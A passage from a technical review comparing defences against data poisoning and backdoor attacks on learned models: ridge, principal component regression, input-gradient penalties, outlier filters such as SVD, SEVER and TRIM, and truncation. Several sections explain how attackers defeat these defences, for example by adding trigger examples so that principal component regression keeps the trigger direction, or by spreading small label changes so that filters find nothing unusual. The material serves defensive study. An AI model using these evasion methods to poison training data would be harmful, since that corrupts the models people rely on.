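H-infinity methods in control engineering are a closer counterpart. The *H-infinity norm* of a system is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size over all disturbances, where size is the square root of the total squared value. For a finite linear system, this norm is the largest singular value. An H-infinity estimator minimises the largest ratio of estimation error size to disturbance size.

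Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath, in *H∞ Optimality Criteria for LMS and Backpropagation*, found that a very simple algorithm does this. The least-mean-squares (LMS) algorithm processes one example at a time and takes a small gradient step after each. If the step size $\mu$ is below a certain limit and the inputs do not die out, LMS guarantees

$$\sum_i e_i^2\;\le\;\frac{\|w^*-w_0\|^2}{\mu}+\sum_i v_i^2 ,$$

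where $w_0$ is the starting guess, $v_i$ the disturbance in each label and $e_i$ the error in predicting the undisturbed label before the update. The largest gain is thus 1.

No algorithm can do better, because an adversary can choose disturbances that make every label agree with the starting guess. With no mismatch to correct, the algorithm keeps its starting weights, and its prediction errors are as large as the disturbances.

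Exact least squares, updated after each example, has no such guarantee. In a test with one weight and inputs of $+1$ or $-1$, Hassibi and colleagues found that its largest gain grew with the number of observations, while the largest gain of LMS stayed at 1. The worst disturbance for least squares opposed the true signal early on and then faded to zero. They also proved a local version of the LMS guarantee for backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks. It holds if the starting weights are close to the true ones and the disturbances are small.

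H-infinity estimation and the minimax regulariser both limit a largest singular value, but neither could minimise only the gain from label changes, because a model that ignores its data has zero gain. Hassibi and colleagues avoid this by counting the error of the starting guess as part of the disturbance, so an algorithm that never learns also has a large gain. Hu and Duan instead add the expected error from clean data to the attacker's damage. Their regulariser therefore weakens to the ordinary one as the attacker's budget shrinks. H-infinity estimators, by contrast, are designed for the worst disturbance of any size, and Hassibi and colleagues call them "over conservative".

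## Ridge, gradient penalties and data filtering compared

Hu and Duan designed their regulariser to lower the largest singular value of $S$. Most other defences act on a different matrix, such as the features, the gradients of individual examples or the model's sensitivity to its inputs. Some leave the largest singular value of $S$ unchanged, and a few can raise it.

### Uniform ridge

A ridge penalty adds the same curvature to the loss in every parameter direction. For label changes in linear regression, this lowers every gain and keeps it at or below $1/(2\sqrt{n\lambda})$ for any data. A zero-mean attack with budget $M$ can therefore add at most $M/(4n\lambda)$ to the expected squared error in the parameters.

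The penalty's effect on feature changes is less predictable, because the penalty also alters the clean weights and residuals that enter $S$. In the regression with features 1 and 2 and labels 2 and 4, the gain for feature changes falls from 0.89 without a penalty to zero at $\lambda=5$, then rises to 0.11 at $\lambda=15$.

A uniform penalty also acts on directions that need no protection, but this can do surprisingly little harm. The worked example for the minimax regulariser had three directions, with $s=1$, 2 and 10, and a budget of 5. The worst-case risk was 1.96 with the ordinary penalty of 1 in every direction and 1.26 with the minimax penalties. Raising the uniform penalty to about 3.2 lowers the risk to 1.31, which is 93% of the improvement from the minimax penalties. Clean error in the $s=10$ direction rises only from 0.0099 to 0.0104, because the data there outweigh the penalty.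 The top singular direction moves from the $s=1$ direction to the $s=2$ direction.

Uniform ridge does much worse when the old model is reliable in some directions and wrong in others. Suppose there are eleven directions with $s=1$, and the old model's expected squared error is 10 in one of them and 0.1 in each of the others. With the same noise and budget as before, the best uniform penalty gives a worst-case risk of 6.5, compared with 4.7 for the minimax penalties. Uniform ridge has to use the same penalty in all eleven directions, although the model should learn quickly in the first and barely move in the other ten.

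The developer also has to choose the strength of the penalty, often using data that the attacker may have altered. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) mentions setting it by cross-validation on the training data or with a separate validation set. In the two-example regression, raising the second label from 4 to 5 gives a ridge slope of $12/(5+\lambda)$. With clean validation data, the developer would choose $\lambda=1$, which restores the true slope of 2. With validation data that contains the same poison, the developer would choose $\lambda=0$ and get a slope of 2.4. If the attacker lowers the label to 3 instead, the slope is $8/(5+\lambda)$, and any ridge penalty makes the error larger. A developer with a trusted validation set would then choose $\lambda=0$, which leaves the slope at 1.6.

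Ridge is even less dependable against backdoors. Granziol and Flynn calculated how often a triggered input receives the attacker's label in their ridge model, and found that this rate did not consistently rise or fall as the penalty increased. For values typical of the MNIST digits, with about 77 examples per feature and 1% poison, a stronger penalty tended to help the attacker.

When examples far outnumber features, raising the ridge penalty $\lambda$ increases the trigger's influence relative to the rest of the weights. In the paper's formulas, the weight along the trigger is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda+\alpha^2\theta)$, where $\alpha$ is the trigger's strength and $\theta$ is the poisoned share of the data. The random part of the weights is proportional to $1/(1+\lambda)$. If $\alpha^2\theta=1$, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 cuts the trigger's weight by a third and the random part by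 half. The clean labels in this model have no relation to the features, so there is no true signal to compare the trigger with.

Granziol and Flynn saw a similar tendency in a deep network trained on CIFAR-10. At normal learning rates and low levels of poison, weaker weight decay reduced the attack's success. With 0.1% poison, lowering the learning rate from 0.03 to 0.01 also cut attack success from 77% to 2%, although clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 84.9%. With 1% poison, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time at the lower learning rate.

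Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) warn in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that more regularisation can make a classifier more vulnerable, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned examples. Under the hinge loss of a support vector machine, an example stops contributing to the weight updates once the model classifies it with enough margin, so a poisoned example that the model cannot fit keeps contributing.

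### Dropping weak directions

If the attacker can change only the labels, principal component regression has the same effect on $S$ as an infinite penalty along the directions it drops and no penalty along the $k$ directions it keeps. The largest gain for parameter error is then $1/s_k$.

In the three-direction example from the linear regression section, ridge with $n\lambda=9$ reduces the largest gain to 0.167, while principal component regression, which drops the weakest direction, reduces it to 0.333. But ridge also halves the weight that the model learns along the second direction, which principal component regression leaves unchanged.

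The model loses whatever the dropped directions contributed to the labels. In the house-price example, the weak direction is the contrast between floor area and number of rooms. Without it, the model can still price ordinary houses well, but it cannot separate the effect of floor area on price from the effect of room count, so it may misprice a house with many small rooms.

Keeping direction $j$ leaves an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/s_j^2$ from label noise and up to $M/s_j^2$ from the attack, while dropping it leaves $w_j^2$, the square of the true weight. With noise variance 0.25 and a budget of 0.25, keeping the weakest direction gives an error of up to 2. Dropping it gives $w_3^2$, plus 0.03 because the attacker switches to the second direction. The developer should therefore drop it unless $|w_3|$ is larger than about 1.4.

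If damage means the error in the training predictions, dropping the direction does not lower the worst case, because all three label gains equal 1 without a penalty. The lost signal also matters less by this measure, since the training inputs hardly vary along that direction, but it could matter a lot on a population that varies more there.

The method also chooses directions by how much the features vary, so an attacker who can add examples can influence the choice. In the three-direction example, the squared singular values are 100, 9 and 0.25. Ten added examples that contain only a trigger of strength 1, in a direction the clean data do not use, contribute a squared singular value of 10. A developer who keeps two directions would then keep the trigger and drop the second clean direction.

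### Penalising the input gradient

Granziol proposed to defend against backdoors by making the loss less sensitive to the input. The training objective becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[L]+\frac{\kappa}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla_xL\|^2 ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the strength of the penalty. The expected value in the second term is the trace of the input Fisher matrix, $F=\mathbb{E}[\nabla_xL\,\nabla_xL^\top]$. It adds up the squared sensitivities in all input directions. Granziol chose this sum over the single worst direction because it splits into separate contributions from the eigenvectors of $F$. But the sum can fall while the largest term rises. Eigenvalues of 4, 4 and 4 add up to 12, and eigenvalues of 5, 1 and 1 add up to 7.

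Granziol states a theorem that would rule this out, in which training never increases the sensitivity in any fixed direction. The proof does not establish it. It follows only the penalty's contribution to training, although fitting the data can make the model steeper. It also assumes that $AF+FA$ has no negative eigenvalues because $A$ and $F$ have none, where $A$ describes how the input gradients respond to the parameters. A small example shows that this can fail:

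$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad AF+FA=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of the last matrix are $1+\sqrt2$ and $1-\sqrt2$, and the second is negative.

The effect of a gradient penalty on $S$ depends on the model. A linear model has the same slope $w$ at every input, so penalising the squared slope of its predictions is ridge regression, as Granziol notes, and therefore lowers the gains for label changes. The penalty used in training applies to the gradient of the loss, which also contains the model's error on each example, so it matches ridge only approximately.

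For a Gaussian kernel, Granziol interprets the penalty as a longer length scale, $\ell_{\text{eff}}^2=\ell^2+c\kappa$, where $c$ depends on the data. The model then treats nearby inputs as more alike. For two training examples at distance 2 with $n\lambda=1$, doubling the length scale from 1 to 2 raises their similarity from 0.14 to 0.61 and changes the label gains on the training predictions as follows.

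| Length scale | Larger gain | Smaller gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.90 |

Granziol's capacity theorem shows that the penalty lowers the sum of the gains, which measures how much of the data the model can fit. But the penalty raises the largest gain, so the worst label attack of a given size moves the predictions 16% further.

A poison can be both effective and invisible only if a triggered input lies much closer to the poisons than one length scale. A longer scale makes this condition easier to satisfy, although Granziol also argues from the same condition that it makes such poisoning harder. At a fixed distance, doubling the length scale makes the spike for a given attack effect 16 times smaller. The penalty may help for a different reason, since correctly labelled neighbours now have more influence near the trigger and can outweigh the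 poisons.

### Experiments with the gradient penalty

Granziol tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a 110-layer residual network and a small L-shaped trigger. In a separate MNIST experiment without the penalty, Granziol checked a formula for how a trigger changes the weights of a linear regression.

On the CIFAR images, attack success rose with the share of poisoned data and fell as the penalty grew stronger. Clean accuracy also fell with every increase in the penalty. Data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images) was not an effective defence by itself, but combined with the penalty it forced the attacker to poison a much larger share of the data.

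Granziol then trained some of the networks for five times as long. The table shows the results with 2% poison and data augmentation. An epoch is one pass over the training data.

| Penalty $\kappa$ | Clean accuracy, 90 epochs | Attack success, 90 epochs | Clean accuracy, 450 epochs | Attack success, 450 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| $3\times10^4$ | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
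| $10^5$ | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

With the strongest penalty, the attack almost always failed after 90 epochs but succeeded 71% of the time after 450. The penalty may have worked partly by slowing training, so that the network had not yet learned the trigger after 90 epochs. After 450 epochs, this network had nearly the same accuracy and attack success as the network trained with the middle penalty for 90. Longer training brought a small benefit with the middle penalty, where the network trained for 450 epochs matched the attack success of the weakest-penalty network trained for 90 and was 1.4 points more accurate.

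Granziol concludes that the penalty and augmentation together produce the first known networks "immune to data poisoning". This claim does not hold in general, because the table shows that the same poison became effective again after more training.

The experiments also tracked the top eigenvector of the input Hessian, which revealed the trigger only at higher levels of poison than the attack needed to succeed. With augmentation, the trigger could appear in the wrong part of the image. In another set of runs, where the same examples stayed poisoned throughout training, the trigger sometimes matched a lower eigenvector best. On CIFAR-10 with $\kappa=10^4$, the best match was the third eigenvector at 0.8% poison, the second at 1% and the first at 2%. A detector should therefore check several eigenvectors.

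An attack that slightly warps the whole image was easier to detect this way. The warping is hard to notice by eye, but it left a grid pattern in the top eigenvector when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

Granziol and Flynn had already used the eigenvector to repair a model without retraining it. They poisoned 10% of the MNIST images outside the target class, and the trigger was clearly visible in the top eigenvector. Removing each input's component along that eigenvector blocked the attack with little harm to clean inputs. The repair depends on the trigger being visible in the eigenvector. When they reduced the amount of poison on CIFAR-10, the trigger stopped being clearly visible there long before the attack stopped working.

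None of these experiments measured the largest singular value of $S$, so they cannot settle whether the penalty lowers it in deep networks.

### Filters that remove unusual examples

Filtering methods are meant to remove poisoned examples before training. The *SVD defence*, as Koh and colleagues define it, assumes that clean examples lie close to the strongest directions of the feature matrix. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the matrix's total squared size and removes the examples that lie furthest from them.

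This makes sense against added examples, which do the most harm in directions where the clean data vary little. But the filter uses only the features, so it cannot detect changes to the labels, and it can even make them more harmful. In the three-direction example, the rule keeps two directions and removes examples with large components along the third. If the examples are normally distributed along that direction, the most extreme 5% account for 28% of the squared variation there. Removing them raises the squared gain in that direction from 4 to 5.5, so the worst label attack does 39% more damage to the parameters.

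Two other filters score each example by how far it lies from the average along a top singular direction, then remove the examples with the highest scores. *Spectral signatures*, a defence against backdoors, applies this method to the features that a trained network computes for the examples of each class. *SEVER* applies it to the gradient of the loss on each example.

The reasoning behind such filters is that a small group of examples cannot move an average far without increasing the variance in some direction. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples is bad, and let $d$ be the distance between the average gradients of the bad and the good examples. The separation between the two groups adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)d^2$ to the variance along the line that joins them. If the largest eigenvalue of the gradients' covariance is $\Lambda$, this cannot exceed $\Lambda$, and the bad examples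 shift the overall average by

$$\varepsilon d\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon\Lambda}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

With 3% bad examples and $\Lambda=1$, the shift is at most 0.18. If $\Lambda$ is too large, the filter removes the highest-scoring examples and runs again. Training without a penalty ends where the average gradient is zero, so the good examples' average gradient is then also close to zero.

This bounds the push on the parameters, but $S$ also depends on how far the parameters move. In the three-direction example, the curvature of the training loss along the weakest direction is only 0.0025. An attacker with a budget of 0.25 can shift the average gradient by 0.0025 in that direction and move the weights by 1, the full length of the clean weight vector used earlier. The individual gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.5 along the strongest direction, so the filter would detect nothing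 unusual. If the attack is spread evenly across the examples, each label changes by about 0.05, a tenth of the model's typical error, so there is no small group of bad examples to remove.

### How filters fared against attackers

A filter usually has to estimate what normal data look like from data that already contain the poison. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* tested this effect on filters that remove examples far from the centre of their class, using the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s with 30% poison. The approximate upper bound on test error was 7% when the filter used the true class centres, but an attack raised the error to 40% when the filter estimated the centres from the poisoned data.

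In 2018, Koh and colleagues tested attacks against five kinds of filter, including the SVD defence. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%, and that of a film review classifier from 12% to 29%. The older attacks they tried all failed against the same filters, so testing with only those would have made the filters look much safer than they were.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues have since found similar weaknesses in regression. They tested defences on data about loans, heart disease, house prices and appliance energy use. Some of their attacks were designed only to do damage, while others did less damage so that they would look less suspicious. The attacker did not know which defence the developer used. The models already had a ridge penalty, so the comparison shows what each defence added to ridge.

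Most defences increased the model's test error against the stealthiest attacks. Even against attacks that weren't designed to evade detection, some defences helped only when the poison was a small share of the data, for example below 15%. SEVER worked well at low levels of poison but worse at high ones, as did TRIM, a method from Jagielski and colleagues that repeatedly retrains on the examples with the smallest errors. The defences generally did worse on neural networks than on linear models.

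In a test on synthetic data, TRIM began to miss poisoned examples when they made up around 24% of the data, even though the researchers gave it the number of poisoned examples. They believe that this much poison pulls the model towards the poisoned examples until the clean ones have errors just as large. Removing the examples with the largest errors then removes clean data.

DUTI, which looks for the training examples that most affect the error on a small trusted dataset, did well except on the house prices. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also proposed BayesClean, a defence that needs neither trusted data nor an estimate of how much poison there is. It fits a Bayesian linear regression and rejects labels outside the model's predicted range. When the poison conflicts with the clean data, the estimated noise grows and the range widens, so the defence rejects fewer clean examples.

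BayesClean outperformed most other defences when poison made up more than 20% to 30% of the data. But the attacks were not designed to evade it, and the older filters had also seemed effective until attackers took them into account.

### Truncation

Truncation keeps every example but limits how much each can contribute. In the ridge model of Halder and colleagues, the developer chooses a cutoff $\tau$ and scales down any example whose contribution to $X^\top X$ or $X^\top y$ exceeds it. The clean data are heavy-tailed, and their rare, very large examples carry real information. Lowering the cutoff loses some of this information, while raising it gives the poison more influence. In the model, the poisoned labels grow with the cutoff, as they would if the attacker knew it.

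In the limit of no ridge penalty, the best cutoff depends on how much data there is. Let $q$ describe the tails, so that the chance of an example exceeding size $t$ falls as $t^{-q}$. If the number of features grows in proportion to the number of examples, the excess error at poison rate $\varepsilon$ is

$$K\tau^{-q}+C\varepsilon\tau^2 ,$$

where $K$ and $C$ do not depend on $\tau$ or $\varepsilon$. The best cutoff grows as $\varepsilon^{-1/(q+2)}$ when the poison becomes rarer, and the error falls as $\varepsilon^{q/(q+2)}$. With ample data for every feature, the error is instead proportional to

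$$\big(A\tau^{-(q-1)}+B\varepsilon\tau\big)^2 ,$$

and falls as $\varepsilon^{2-2/q}$ at the best cutoff.

For $q=2$, the two exponents are 0.5 and 1, so reducing the poison a hundredfold reduces the error tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. When data are scarce, a single poisoned example can dominate a feature's weight because each feature has only a few clean examples. With plentiful data, every feature has some poison, but the clean examples dilute it. Simulations matched both exponents for $q$ between 1.5 and 4.

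The developer has to know the poison rate to choose the cutoff well. When $q=2$ and data are scarce, the error is about twice what the right cutoff would achieve if the true rate is 16 times the assumed one.

Truncation does not reliably lower the largest singular value of $S$. If an example's contribution to $X^\top y$ is above the cutoff, a small change to its label has no effect, and its column of $S$ is zero. But scaling down $X^\top X$ also reduces the curvature of the loss, so the labels of examples below the cutoff can have more influence on the weights. The defence works better against a few very large poisons than against many small changes.

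### The defences side by side

| Defence | What it acts on | Largest singular value of $S$ | Cost | Measured results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regulariser | $S$, through a separate penalty in each direction | Lowers it to the chosen cap | Slower learning in protected directions | Accuracy rose faster than with EWC under frequent attacks |
| Uniform ridge | Stiffness, equally in all parameter directions | Lowers it for label changes, but not always for feature changes | Shrinks every weight | More ridge tended to help backdoors in the range Granziol and Flynn considered realistic |
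| Principal component regression | Features | Lowers it for parameter error, but not for training predictions | Signal in the dropped directions | Fit fell sharply once feature changes could swap a kept direction for a dropped one |
| Input-gradient penalty | Input Fisher matrix | Lowers it for linear models, but can raise it for Gaussian kernels | Clean accuracy | Attack success of 7% after 90 epochs and 71% after 450, at the strongest penalty Granziol tested with 2% poison |
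| SVD defence | Features | Can raise it by removing clean variation | Unusual clean examples | Spam-filter error rose from 3% to 24% in the attacks by Koh and colleagues |
| Spectral signatures and SEVER | Network features or per-example gradients | No guaranteed reduction | Clean examples with high scores | SEVER did worse at high levels of poison in tests by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues |
| Truncation | Each example's contribution to the fit | Can lower or raise it | Information in rare, large examples | Simulations by Halder and colleagues matched the predicted exponents |
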